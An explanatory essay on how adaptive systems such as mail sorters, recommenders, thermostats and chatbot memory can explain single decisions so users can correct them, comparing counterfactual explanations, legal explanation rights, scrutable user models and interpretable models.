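# Explaining Single Decisions So That Users Can Correct Adaptive Systems

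## What it means to explain and to correct an adaptive system

An adaptive system is software that changes its behaviour towards a user based on data about that user or the user's feedback. For example, after a few months of use, two people's copies of the same adaptive mail program will file the same message in different places. *Adaptive Interfaces and Agents* (Jameson, 2007) distinguished such systems from adaptable ones, which change only when the user picks an option.

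Many households use several adaptive systems. The Nest Learning Thermostat builds a heating schedule from the times when people turn the temperature up or down. According to Google's *Use Smart Schedule on your Nest Learning Thermostat (4th gen)*, it can also shift the night setting or add energy-saving periods based on a phone's location or its own motion sensor. Instagram infers a person's interests from recent activity and picks videos to match. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta, which owns Instagram, now shows people part of the list of these interests and lets them edit it. ChatGPT carries details from one conversation into the next. When OpenAI introduced this memory in April 2024, it relied on strong cues, such as a request to remember a trip. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a background process now compiles a summary of the user from many past chats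 without the user having to ask.

Jameson divided the work of any adaptive system into two steps. The system first gathers information about the person and builds a user model, which is whatever it stores or infers about them. It then applies the user model to the current situation and acts. Some user models are easy to read, such as Instagram's list of interests, but others are not. Hu, Koren and Volinsky's *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets* describes a television recommender that represents each viewer as a row of typically 20 to 200 numbers, none of which has a name.

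A mental model, by contrast, is the user's own idea of how the system works. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) defines it by its use, which is to let people predict how the system will behave. A system may have a detailed user model of someone whose mental model of the system is badly wrong.

### Why users need to correct these systems

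Jameson noted that people often do not bother to rate things unless rating is a necessary part of what they are doing. Designers therefore use evidence from what people do anyway, such as buying, clicking and scrolling, which is hard to interpret. For example, if a web page stays open for four minutes, designers cannot tell from that which paragraphs, if any, the user read.

Hu and colleagues, whose recommender had only viewing records, describe the difficulties in more detail. Behaviour contains almost no negative evidence, since a viewer who never watched a show may dislike it or may never have heard of it. The positive evidence is noisy, because people buy gifts and fall asleep in front of the television. The amount of viewing can also mislead, since someone may watch a favourite film once but watch a series they merely like every week. Hu and colleagues treated any viewing as a sign of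 liking and used the amount of viewing to measure confidence in that sign. Confidence was 1 + 40r, where r is the number of times the person watched the whole show. A programme that someone slept through once from start to finish therefore counts as liked with a confidence of 41, while the assumption that the same person does not care for a show they never switched on has a confidence of 1. The formula is a sensible way to treat millions of records, but it cannot distinguish viewers who were watching from those who were asleep.

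Adaptive systems also often have too little data to learn from. Kulesza and colleagues imagine an engineer, Alice, who wants her mail program to sort messages from her colleague Bob by topic: the office sports pool, a joint project, or neither. She does not have enough mail from Bob to teach a program the difference, and by the time she does, the hockey season may be over. In a similar example from OpenAI, a user asks for a dinner recommendation in Singapore, flies home, and keeps getting suggestions for Singapore. A system's own behavior can make the shortage worse. Jameson pointed out that Amazon tended to recommend books similar to those a customer had already rated and then invite ratings of the recommended books, so it might never gather much evidence about the rest of the customer's taste.

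We should expect mistakes of this sort even from a system that works as its makers intended. Usually only the user can recognise them, because no one else knows who was asleep, who the present was for, or whether the trip is over.

### A mail sorter with two folders

In an invented example, Alice's mail sorter has two folders, "project" and "sports", with equal numbers of messages and words. For each word in its list, the sorter keeps a ratio showing how much more common the word is in one folder than in the other. Bob writes to suggest a meeting about the hockey pool. Three words in his message are evidence for one folder over the other: "Bob" for project at 2:1, "hockey" for sports at 8:1, and "meeting" for project at 10:1. Every other word is equally common in both folders.

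The sorter combines these ratios by a standard method, naive Bayes, which Kulesza and colleagues also used in EluciDebug, their prototype mail program. The method starts from the relative size of the folders and multiplies by the ratio of each word, once for every time the word occurs. It is "naive" because it treats each word as a separate piece of evidence, as if "hockey" and "meeting" had nothing to do with one another. In symbols:

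Pr(project | message) / Pr(sports | message) = Pr(project) / Pr(sports) × the product, over all words in the message, of Pr(word | project) / Pr(word | sports)

With equal folders the first fraction on the right is 1. "Hockey" counts against project, so its ratio enters as 1/8:

1 × 2 × 1/8 × 10 = 2.5

The odds are 2.5:1 for "project", a probability of 2.5 / 3.5, or 71%. So the sorter files the message under "project", but Alice wanted it in "sports".

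A local explanation accounts for one decision; a global explanation accounts for how the model behaves across all its inputs. Schwalbe and Finzel (2021), in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, draw the line in the same place. For Alice's sorter the two look like this, with a few further words made up to fill out the global list:

| Factor | Local explanation of Bob's message | Global explanation of the sorter |
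|---|---|---|
| Folder sizes | 1:1 | 1:1 |
| "Bob" | 2:1 project | 2:1 project |
| "hockey" | 8:1 sports | 8:1 sports |
| "meeting" | 10:1 project | 10:1 project |
| "budget" | | 6:1 project |
| "playoffs" | | 9:1 sports |
| "Thursday" | | 4:1 sports |
| Every other word in the list | | its own ratio |

The left-hand column shows Alice that "meeting" outweighed "hockey". It omits "Thursday", which shouldn't count as evidence for sports but does, presumably because the pool's organiser writes on Thursdays. The right-hand column includes "Thursday", along with several thousand other lines if her mailbox is of ordinary size.

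Even the full list omits the word counts from which the sorter estimates its ratios. The sorter adds one to each count so that a word missing from a folder does not force the probability to zero. If "meeting" appears nine times in project mail and never in sports mail, the ratio is (9 + 1) / (0 + 1), or 10:1. If it appears 99 times in project mail and nine times in sports mail, the ratio is (99 + 1) / (9 + 1), also 10:1. Alice might want to treat these two cases very differently, but she cannot tell from either column which one she has.

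### Explanations after the fact, and records at the time

Alice's sorter is globally interpretable, meaning that a person can read and follow its whole decision rule. Its local explanation consists of numbers that the sorter itself multiplied. A row of 200 unnamed numbers offers no such explanation, so designers use post hoc explanations, which a separate method computes after the decision. For example, the method may record which outputs follow from which inputs and fit a simpler model that imitates the pattern. Schwalbe and Finzel call this simpler model a surrogate model and describe it as approximate.

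Local explanations also differ in form. The three ratios are a feature attribution, which gives each factor a score for its contribution. A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different to change the decision. For example, Bob's message would have gone to "sports" if it had not contained the word "meeting". Some local explanations confuse users more than they help them. Jameson reports that Amazon recommended a DVD of *The Island* to a customer because he had rated a Sony laptop highly. The reason was correct as far as it went, since the site worked from overlaps between the customers of different products, but it is hard to see what the customer should have done with it.

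A decision log is a record that the system makes, at the time of a decision, of the inputs, retrieved data, rules and model version it used. Adaptive systems need such records more than fixed ones do. If Alice asks on Friday why her sorter misfiled a message on Monday, it will have counted four more days of mail, and an explanation based on Friday's ratios may not fit Monday's decision. Some consumer products offer a rough equivalent. ChatGPT may list the past chats, saved memories or files that contributed to a personalised reply, although OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that these sources may not include every factor. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026), a study of a companion chatbot, proposes the same kind of link between a reply and the memories behind it. Such a log shows the user what the system used, but not necessarily how much each item counted.

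### Three things a user may want to correct

Alice may want no more than to have this message in the right folder. She drags it to "sports", and the decision is corrected.

Or she may want to correct something that the system holds about her. Suppose that last month she accidentally dropped a hockey message into "project", and the sorter has counted its words as project words ever since. The decision that annoys her today may be reasonable given that false record. In a chatbot, the entry might be a home town or a diet. Some entries are things the user said and others are the system's inferences, and *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) argues that an interface should distinguish the two. In its example, a person asks a chatbot for help with a short email requesting sick leave. The chatbot can plausibly infer a job title, relations with the manager and an illness, though the person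 has mentioned none of them. A user can check a stored statement against memory, but may not have known about an inference. Guo and colleagues add that reacting to single items is a poor way to correct an inference, because the reaction does not reveal what lasting preference the system had inferred or whether the correction persisted.

The third possibility is that the records are fine but the rule is wrong. The program may give "meeting" too much weight, or a mention of hockey should decide the label whoever the sender is. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) contrasts this sort of correction with relabelling. A user who tells the program that a colleague's message about baseball is personal gives it a correct answer, but can't directly control which words it will rely on next time. Recommenders let users change both the records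 and the rule. *SteerEval* (2026), a framework for testing how well users can steer recommenders, mentions revising one's item history, rewriting a profile in plain language, and adjusting the weight of tags.

One action often does several of these jobs at once. When someone turns up a learning thermostat, it warms the room tonight and also uses the adjustment as evidence for its schedule, even if the person was only thinking of tonight. Google offers a "Suggestions" setting that separates the two effects by having the thermostat propose schedule changes and wait for consent. In ChatGPT, by contrast, one correction may take several actions. The option "Don't mention this again" reduces future references to a fact but leaves its source in place, and deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a saved memory that came from it.

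Much of the dispute about explanations arises because people have different corrections in mind. Alice needs no explanation to move Bob's message, since she can read it. To repair a false record, she has to see the record, though perhaps not its weight in any formula. To change the rule, she has to find out that "meeting" is too strong and have some way of weakening it. Someone thinking mainly of stale facts in a chatbot and someone thinking mainly of badly learned rules can therefore argue about whether local explanations are enough without contradicting each other.

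### Where the disagreement lies

Even with that clarification, some disagreement remains about how much understanding control requires. A user can understand what a system will do without being able to control it. Jameson gives the example of older Microsoft programs, whose menus hid rarely used commands. A user who clicked on a hidden command could predict with certainty that it would move to the main menu, but could not prevent it.

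There are three views about what users need to correct an adaptive system. The first is that an accurate account of the factors behind each decision is enough, because people notice faults in particular cases and can respond to them there. The second is that users can correct only what they can read in full. This idea underlies scrutable user models, which are profiles that people can open, question and edit. In contrast to both, the third is that explanations matter less than controls whose effects users can predict, together with tests of whether those effects occurred.

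Five questions divide these positions, and Bob's message is enough to pose them all.

1. Are the reported reasons the real ones? An explanation is faithful if it names the factors that in fact drove the decision, and complete if it leaves out no factor that mattered. Alice's three ratios pass on both counts because her sorter used nothing else that could tip the result. With an opaque model, somebody has to check.
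2. Can users find faults from single cases? This message exposes "meeting" and says nothing of "Thursday".
3. Does a correction reach the right other decisions? Its effect on them, wanted or unwanted, is its carry-over. Weakening "meeting" would rescue Bob's message and might misfile an invitation to next week's project review.
4. Does the correction last? The sorter goes on counting, and a busy month of project meetings could restore the old ratio.
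5. What does adaptation that users cannot see do to their trust and control over time? After a year of it Alice may have stopped checking the folders, or she may have gone back to filing everything by hand.

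## The case that reasons for each decision are enough

People hold one another to account without knowing how brains work. When a bank officer refuses a loan, for example, the applicant can ask why and dispute the reasons. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) argues that software can meet the same standard.

The group, which included lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists, began with what US law asks of human decision-makers. They found little consistency about when people owe an explanation. A judge must give reasons for a criminal sentence, for example, while nobody can compel a jury to explain why it believed a witness. They found much more consistency about what an explanation has to contain. It should let an observer tell how far a particular input influenced the outcome, which means answering at least one of three questions:

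1. What were the main factors in the decision?
2. Would changing a certain factor have changed the decision?
3. Why did two similar cases come out differently, or two different cases come out the same?

The first two questions are easy to answer for Bob's message, which went to "project" because of the word "meeting". If last week's message about the hockey pool did go to "sports", the answer to the third may be that Bob did not propose a meeting in it.

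An engineer can get these answers without reading the model, because she can rerun software on altered inputs as often as she likes, which she can't do with a bank officer. To learn whether race affected a refusal, she changes only the applicant's race and checks whether the decision changes. If race did play an improper part, Doshi-Velez and colleagues say, that is all the explanation the law needs. The lender can work out for itself whether to blame the training data or the algorithm.

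They therefore treat the explanation system as separate from the model. For an input x, the model returns a prediction ŷ. The explanation system supplies a rule simple enough for a person to read, which takes the same x and returns its own prediction ỹ. The rule is locally faithful if ŷ and ỹ agree at x and still agree when x changes slightly. An inspector can count how often they agree and list the cases where they don't.

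A system can give reasons for its decisions only if its designers prepare for it. They have to decide in advance which human terms the explanations will use, since a model that takes pixels or thousands of medical codes as input has no ready-made concept of "age" or "diabetes". They also have to store the data behind each decision. A doctor can usually explain a diagnosis later even if she wrote nothing down, but no one can reconstruct a software decision once its inputs have been deleted.

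Doshi-Velez and colleagues also did not want explanations for everything. Requiring even a toaster to explain its decisions might keep it off the market. They argue that society expects an explanation when a decision affects someone other than the decision-maker, when knowing about an error would be useful, and when there is reason to suspect one. Bob's misfiled message meets all three conditions. The hundreds of correctly filed messages do not meet the third, and Alice would not want to read about them anyway.

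### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, named three things a person might want to do with an explanation of a decision: understand why it was made, contest it, and learn what would have to change to get a better result next time. In their main example, a lender tells an applicant that it refused her because her income was £30,000, and that it would have lent to her at £45,000. She now knows that income made the difference. If she really earns £46,000, she has grounds to contest the refusal. If £30,000 is right, she knows how big a pay rise would make it worth applying again.

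To find such statements, Wachter and colleagues turn the usual training procedure around. Training holds the examples fixed and adjusts the model's weights until its outputs fit. Their search holds the weights fixed and adjusts the input. Let x be the applicant's data, f the model, y′ the score she wants and x′ the altered data. The search solves

arg min over x′, max over λ, of: λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

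The first term penalises an x′ that misses the target score, y′. The second, d, penalises distance from the applicant's real data. λ sets the weight of the first term relative to the second. In practice, the search solves for x′, then increases λ and solves again until the score is close enough to y′.

It remains to say what "distance" means when one feature is in pounds and another in years. Wachter and colleagues suggest

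d(x, x′) = the sum, over all features k, of |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k

MAD_k, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance between people's values for feature k and the median value of that feature. Dividing by it makes a change count as small if people commonly differ by that much.

Suppose, to make up a simple case, that a lender's score is income minus three times existing debts, both in thousands of pounds, and that it lends at 15 or above. An applicant with an income of £30,000 and debts of £10,000 scores 0. The MAD is £10,000 for income and £2,000 for debts. Here are three ways for her to reach 15:

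| Change | New score | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Income up £15,000 | 45 − 30 = 15 | 15/10 = 1.5 |
| Debts down £5,000 | 30 − 15 = 15 | 5/2 = 2.5 |
| Income up £7,500 and debts down £2,500 | 37.5 − 22.5 = 15 | 0.75 + 1.25 = 2.0 |

The search settles on the first. With λ at 0.01, it stops at an income of £40,000, which is too low. It reaches £44,500 with λ at 0.1 and £44,950 with λ at 1, so the lender can tell her the figure is £45,000. If the formula squared the scaled changes before adding them, the nearest answer would be about £11,000 more income and £1,300 less debt. That is harder to explain, which is one reason Wachter and colleagues prefer plain sums, as these tend to leave most features unchanged.

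They tried the method on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. With a crude distance measure, the search proposed impossible changes, including a grade average of −1.6. With the measure above, and with race restricted to the two values in the data, it gave results that fit in a sentence. For example, the network would have predicted average grades for one student if their exam score had been 34. The student would not have needed to know about any of the network's 941 weights.

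The nearest change may still be the wrong one to mention. The MAD reflects how much people differ, which is a poor guide to what a given applicant can change. Someone with savings and no prospect of a raise would much rather hear about paying down debts than about earning more. Wachter and colleagues accept this and recommend giving several different counterfactuals instead of only the closest.

These arguments were made for lenders and courts, and they apply only partly to adaptive systems. Contesting a loan refusal because the lender had the wrong income is much like correcting a false record in a chatbot's memory. But none of the three aims is to change the rule. Wachter and colleagues grant that an applicant may want to know why the lender considers income, but point out that she can contest a decision based on income without knowing why. That seems right for a bank, whose customers don't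 expect to rewrite its lending policy, but Alice expects some say in how her own mail program weighs "meeting".

### Practical reasons to explain one case at a time

People usually want software to explain a decision because they have noticed a mistake, not because they set out to audit it. Doshi-Velez and colleagues mention a self-driving car that swerves off an empty road, where a single observation is enough to infer an error. Most errors in a mail sorter or a recommender are less dramatic, but users notice them the same way.

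Giving the reason for a wrong decision also helps the user find what to correct. Under EU data protection law, people can have inaccurate records about themselves corrected, but Wachter and colleagues noted that a company need not say which records most influenced a decision. Someone with a long history might have to check tens of thousands of items. A counterfactual narrows the search to a few items, and ChatGPT can help in a similar way by showing the memories behind a reply.

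A description of the whole model has the opposite problem, because it contains more than a user can take in. Wachter and colleagues contrasted networks that already had more than ten million parameters with an old estimate that people can hold about seven items in working memory. It is hard to imagine Alice reading even the several thousand ratios in her sorter because of one message about hockey.

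The last practical argument is that a company can keep a decision log even for a model that nobody understands, since recording the inputs and the output doesn't require understanding how they are related. Wachter and colleagues suggest either computing the counterfactuals at the moment of decision or archiving the model so that someone can compute them later. Storage costs money, and the log contains personal data, which Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out is often deleted deliberately to protect privacy. Engineers know how to deal with these problems, whereas nobody knows how to make a very large network readable to its users.

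### What the law requires

Lawmakers and courts have largely taken this view for decisions with serious consequences. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In 2017 Wachter and colleagues read this as a right to a general overview of the system. They concluded that the GDPR contained no binding right to have an individual decision explained, which was partly why they proposed that companies offer counterfactuals anyway.

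The EU's highest court has since gone further. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerned a woman, known as CK, whom a mobile phone operator had refused a contract costing €10 a month. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked how the firm had arrived at her score, it told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". An Austrian court found this inadequate. Another then appointed an expert to say what CK should get, and he asked for a great deal:

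- the personal data that went into each factor
- the mathematical formula
- the value CK received for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value
- a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the rest

According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's own summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a way that lets the person understand which of her data it used and how. It could be appropriate to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, which is effectively a counterfactual explanation. Simply handing over an algorithm is not concise or intelligible enough. If the company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the data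 protection authority or a court, which then decides how much she may see.

The person can use the explanation to challenge the decision. Where the GDPR permits a fully automated decision because of a contract or the person's consent, Article 22 gives her at least the right to have a human intervene, to express her point of view and to contest the decision. A scoring firm can still be covered even if, like Dun & Bradstreet in CK's case, it did not itself refuse the person anything. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Court held in 2023 that a credit score counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to deal with someone.

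Article 86 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, extends the idea to decisions in which a human also took part. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. If such a decision significantly affects someone and she believes it harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article gives her no separate right to have the decision reversed, so she would have to use the explanation in a complaint or in a claim under another law. The Act's rules for high-risk systems take effect in stages, some of which are still to come.

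US lenders have had a duty of this kind for decades. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must give the specific principal reasons, or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. It can't simply say that she failed to meet its internal standards or fell short of a qualifying score. If the refusal relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also entitles her to a free copy and lets her dispute errors with the agency that compiled it. But the official commentary on Regulation B does not require the lender to say how or why a factor counted against her. If the notice lists "length of employment", she can check whether the lender has her starting date right, but she does not learn how many more years she needs. The notice therefore helps her contest the decision more than it helps her plan for the next one.

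These rules do little for Alice, because a misfiled message has no legal effect and is unlikely to count as having a similarly significant effect. But the law does provide evidence that companies can give reasons for single decisions on a large scale, and that judges consider such reasons more useful to the person concerned than a formula.

### Whether the rule is fair to everyone

A reason given to one person doesn't show how the system treats everyone else. Wachter and colleagues published explanations for five law students. For the two Black students, the smallest change that would have produced an average prediction included becoming white, while the three white students needed only a different exam score. A white student who read only her own explanation could not have told that the network used race.

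Wachter and colleagues point out that a counterfactual that changes someone's race shows that the decision depended on race, but one that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant. They think large-scale statistics are probably the best way to find systematic bias. Doshi-Velez and colleagues agree that some discrimination shows up only in aggregate.

They reply that statistics are also incomplete, because they don't explain individual decisions. If a lender approves more men than women with similar finances, that is good evidence of bias, but it can't establish why the lender refused a particular woman, who may have been turned down for her debts. She needs a reason for her own case, even though a regulator needs the figures. Publishing the list of inputs doesn't show whether a model is biased either, because the model can infer gender or age from something like shopping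 habits. Testing for this requires collecting the sensitive data. Wachter and colleagues would also let outside auditors request counterfactuals directly from companies, so that an auditor could compare many people's explanations.

I think this is a good reply, but it narrows the claim. Reasons for single decisions may be enough for a person who wants to correct her own case, but not for judging the system. This matters less with a personal mail sorter, which has no other applicants to treat unfairly. However, it might also misfile Alice's other messages, and she is the only person likely to check on them.

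### Whether partial explanations mislead people

An explanation of one decision leaves things out, and people may act on a wrong guess about what is missing. Vo, Chau and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning*, studied this mathematically, using car insurance as an example. The customer wants a lower premium but has to pay for whatever she changes to get it. If the insurer shows her a simplified model instead of the real one, she may pay for a change that isn't worth it.

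To put invented numbers on this, suppose that the simplified model suggests that a tracking device would cut her premium by £200. The real model would cut it by only £50. The device costs £120, so she expects to gain £80 and instead loses £70. Vo and colleagues derive a condition that an explanation must meet to rule out such losses whatever the customer's costs. Let g be the real model's premium, f the simplified model's, x₀ her present situation and x any change that would lower her real premium. Then

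f(x₀) − f(x) ≤ g(x₀) − g(x)

The simplified model must never predict a bigger saving than the real model would deliver. Here it predicts £200, but the real model would deliver £50. Two popular methods are LIME, which fits a simple model around a single case, and SHAP, which computes feature attributions. Neither method's design guarantees that it meets this condition.

Wachter and colleagues had noticed a related problem. They fitted straight lines to a single-input curve around the same point, varying only how much of the curve each line had to cover. Some lines rose and others fell. A person who wanted a score of −10 and trusted one of these lines would have chosen an input where the real score was 91.5.

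Both papers answer the objection with counterfactuals. If the insurer tells the customer that her premium with the device would be £50 lower, she can compare this with the £120 and keep her money. Vo and colleagues point out that a recommendation can't leave someone worse off if she follows it only when it benefits her and otherwise changes nothing. They also show that such recommendations can bring about any harmless response, so an insurer never needs a vaguer explanation to get one.

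The guarantee depends on people behaving as they do in the model. A customer who hears about the tracking device might reason that the insurer rewards caution and buy a dashboard camera, which the insurer ignores. In real life, one change also often brings others. Our loan applicant might reach £45,000 by moving to a new job, but the lender also counts years with the same employer. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and note that a counterfactual can cover several changes at once, which helps if the lender can guess which ones go together.

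The advice also no longer holds if the company retrains its model before the person has acted on it. Wachter and colleagues suggest that a lender could promise by contract to honour the stated terms for a set period. The applicant would then have until next June, for example, to reach £45,000, even if the model changed in the meantime.

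## The case that users need to see the whole model

Alice could not have learned from Bob's message that her mail sorter misuses the word "Thursday". To find such a fault before it causes a mistake, she has to look beyond the individual decision. Judy Kay, a computer scientist at the University of Sydney, has argued since the 1990s that people should be able to inspect everything in an adaptive system's model of them. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, wants the rule that turns data into decisions to be simple enough to read.

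### User models that people can question

In *Scrutability for Personalised Interfaces* (2001), Kay imagines a woman called Jane who reads Mynews, an electronic newspaper that picks stories to suit her. Jane wonders why it classes her as liking Flipper films. Perhaps she rated several highly, or ordered some from an online shop that passes its data to the newspaper. Kay wants Jane to be able to see both this conclusion and the evidence for it. In *Learner Control* (2001), Kay calls a user model scrutable if its owner can see what it contains and the processes that led to its conclusions.

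Kay's main reason for showing users the whole model is that people should be able to feel in control. Once Jane knows that Mynews chose her headlines, she will wonder what other readers see and whether she is missing something. Explanations of single decisions help her little with this, because she can only ask about the stories she got.

*Learner Control* adds some practical reasons. Users can check a visible model for mistakes, which partly answers the complaint that adaptive systems infer too much from too little evidence. Programmers are more accountable if they know users will look at the model. An open model may also help with "hunting", in which a user tries to work out how the system behaves while the system is adjusting to the user, so neither catches up with the other.

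Kay and Kummerfeld (2023), in *From data to personal user models for life-long, life-wide learners*, turned the idea into a test. An interface passes only if it lets the user answer a list of questions, among them:

- What raw data does the system keep about me, where does it come from, and how do I add or bar a source?
- What does the system infer from the data, how does the inference work, and how do I change it?
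- Where do my data and my user model go, and which application has used this part of the model, and when?

### Keeping the evidence behind each belief

Most programs could not answer these questions even if their makers wanted them to, because they store a conclusion and throw away what led to it. Kay (2000), in *Accretion Representation for Scrutable Student Modelling*, proposed storing the evidence and working out the conclusion only when a program needs it. Personis, a software framework that works this way, goes through four steps, which Personis' *Introduction* sets out:

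1. An application that learns something about the user sends it to the user model. The film shop, for example, reports an order.
2. The model adds the time, the name of the source and the type of evidence, such as an explicit statement by the user. It appends the item to the list for the relevant component, which here is Jane's liking for Flipper films. Earlier items stay where they are.
3. When an application needs to know whether Jane likes Flipper films, it asks the model. A filter selects the evidence that this application may use.
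4. A function called a resolver works out an answer from the selected evidence. It may be very simple or as elaborate as a Bayesian model, and different applications may use different resolvers.

Suppose that Jane bought two Flipper films for her nephew and later told Mynews that she had no interest in them. The component would hold a list like this invented one:

| Date | Source | Type | Evidence |
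|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Film shop | Observed | Ordered a Flipper film |
| 10 March | Film shop | Observed | Ordered another |
| 9 June | Jane | Explicit | "Not interested" |

A resolver that goes by the majority of the evidence infers, by two items to one, that Jane likes Flipper films, while one that goes by the user's latest explicit statement infers that she does not. If Jane keeps getting dolphin stories after 9 June, she can see from the list why her correction failed. She can then change the records by barring the film shop as a source, which leaves only her own statement, or change the rule for interpreting them by switching to the other resolver.

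Because nothing is overwritten, Jane can also ask what the newspaper's model of her contained on 1 May, which makes the list a kind of decision log for the model. Kay's slides *Lifelong learning, learner models and augmented cognition* (2008) show how this might look on screen. A page about one concept in a course lists all the information the teaching program holds about the user's grasp of it, including her own rating and the documents she opened. A control beside the list lets her change how the program interprets the evidence.

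All of this requires named components. Jane can look up "Flipper films", but she couldn't look up the television recommender's unnamed numbers.

### What people did with scrutable systems

A scrutable user model shows users the system's beliefs about them, but they also need to see how those beliefs affect what the system does. Czarkowski and Kay (2003), in *How to give the user a sense of control over the personalization*, tried to show this in Tutor3, a web-based course that includes or leaves out parts of each lesson according to the student's answers to profile questions. The rules were simple. For example, if a student said that he wanted to revise the material, an introductory sentence used "revised" where other students read "learnt". A link at the bottom of the page, "How was this page adapted to you?", led to a list of the answers that had affected it, where the student could open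 a copy of the page with the included text in green and the excluded text in red.

Five people played a fictitious student called Fred and thought aloud. All of them understood that Fred's answers controlled the lessons. But after filling in the profile, three did not realise that they could change the answers later or did not know how, despite a message about this at the top of the screen. Three needed help to find the link to the explanation, one found the link alone, and a browser fault opened the explanation for the fifth. Once there, most could read the colours and use them to change a lesson. One participant never worked out how to get back to the profile.

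Before discovering the explanation, another participant changed Fred's answer and compared the two versions of the page by eye. This revealed the text that Tutor3 had added but not the text it had left out. This supports Kay's point about missing something, because even a user who experiments with the system can overlook an omission.

Five people are too few to estimate how often users would have these difficulties. But an earlier version of the course had 113 registered students, and 29% of them explored how it adapted. Of those, 27% (about nine people) checked what it had included and excluded. Czarkowski and Kay concluded that scrutability is quite difficult to support, and that it would be unwise to attempt more complex user models before people could manage one made of eight questions.

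Cheverst, Byun and colleagues (2005), in *Exploring Issues of User Model Transparency and Proactive Behaviour*, also gave users a learned decision rule to read. Their office control system records temperature, noise, humidity, light and the state of the window, and learns when its user turns on the fan or the heater. They chose a kind of decision tree because it yields rules such as "if the temperature is hot, turn the fan on". The categories overlap, so 26°C counts as hot to degree 0.75 and as mild to degree 0.25. In their worked example, the "hot" rule contributes 0.75 towards turning the fan on and the "mild" rule adds about 0.01. The total of 0.76 exceeds the 0.05 for turning it off. A user who disagrees can switch off a rule, write a new one, or move the boundary between "mild" and "hot".

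Cheverst and colleagues gave a questionnaire to 30 people. Four were developers of the system who had run it in their own offices for about a month; the others judged it from descriptions and screenshots. More than 90% wanted to be able to control such a system as a whole, but respondents found a local explanation, the reason for one action, easiest to understand. A sentence stating that the system had turned on the fan because it was hot and humid was clear to 69%, compared with 59% for the decision tree and only 10% for the table of if-then rules.

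Most of these people had never used the system, and they may have disliked the look of the table more than the idea of reading rules. Defenders of full access can also reply that access to the whole model is useful even to a person who doesn't read all of it. In the same questionnaire, 66% wanted both a basic and an expert view, and more than 60% strongly preferred to see the sensor history only occasionally and on request. Kay had likewise recommended that large user models come with an overview, a more detailed view, and help with vocabulary. A student who finds an entry for "minuend" in her mathematics profile can't correct it until she knows that a minuend is the number from which another is subtracted. With tools like these, Alice could sort her several thousand ratios by strength, or look up the days of the week, instead of reading them all.

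### Decision rules simple enough to read

Tutor3 and the office system used rules that people could follow. Many other systems use models that nobody can understand and rely on a post hoc method to explain the results. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, Rudin (2019) argues that this is a mistake when the decisions have serious consequences.

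Her central argument concerns surrogate models, which are simplified imitations of an original model. If a surrogate agreed with the original on every input, the lender or hospital could use it and discard the original. So as long as anyone still needs the original, the surrogate must differ from it somewhere. If the two agree on 90% of cases, the explanation is wrong for one person in ten, and those people cannot tell that theirs is wrong.

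Rudin disputes that complicated models are worth the trouble for their accuracy when the data come as a table of meaningful features, such as age and income. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will offend again, and which may draw on more than 130 pieces of information. She compares it with a short rule that predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On data from Florida, the rule was about as accurate as COMPAS. Rudin suggests this is unsurprising because many different models often fit a dataset about equally well, and a large collection of good models is likely to include a simple one.

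The argument about surrogates does not refute counterfactual explanations. If a lender reruns its real model with an income of £45,000 and the model approves the loan, the statement "you would have got the loan at £45,000" is true, however complicated the model is. But the applicant learns about only one income. She doesn't learn whether £60,000 would also be enough, and it might not be if the model has picked up some oddity in the data. She could check this if she could see the model's whole curve for income.

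### One curve for each feature

Generalised additive models make such curves visible. The model looks up each feature on its own curve and adds up the results:

log odds of the outcome = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

β₀ is a starting value, x₁ to xₙ are the features and f₁ to fₙ are the curves. Alice's sorter is a close relative. If we take logarithms, its product of ratios becomes a sum, with one number for each occurrence of a word. An additive model allows a whole curve instead, so that risk can rise slowly with age until 65 and steeply afterwards. Because the model only adds, the reader can study one curve at a time. Some versions also include a few terms for pairs of features, which they display as coloured grids.

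*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) used this kind of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die. In a 1990s project on the same problem, a neural network gave the most accurate predictions, but another method, which produced readable rules, learned that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. The data did show this pattern, because hospitals sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which made them more likely to survive. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home might have sent home the patients who most needed treatment. The project's researchers decided against the neural network because it had probably learned the same pattern, and might have learned others that the readable rules had not revealed.

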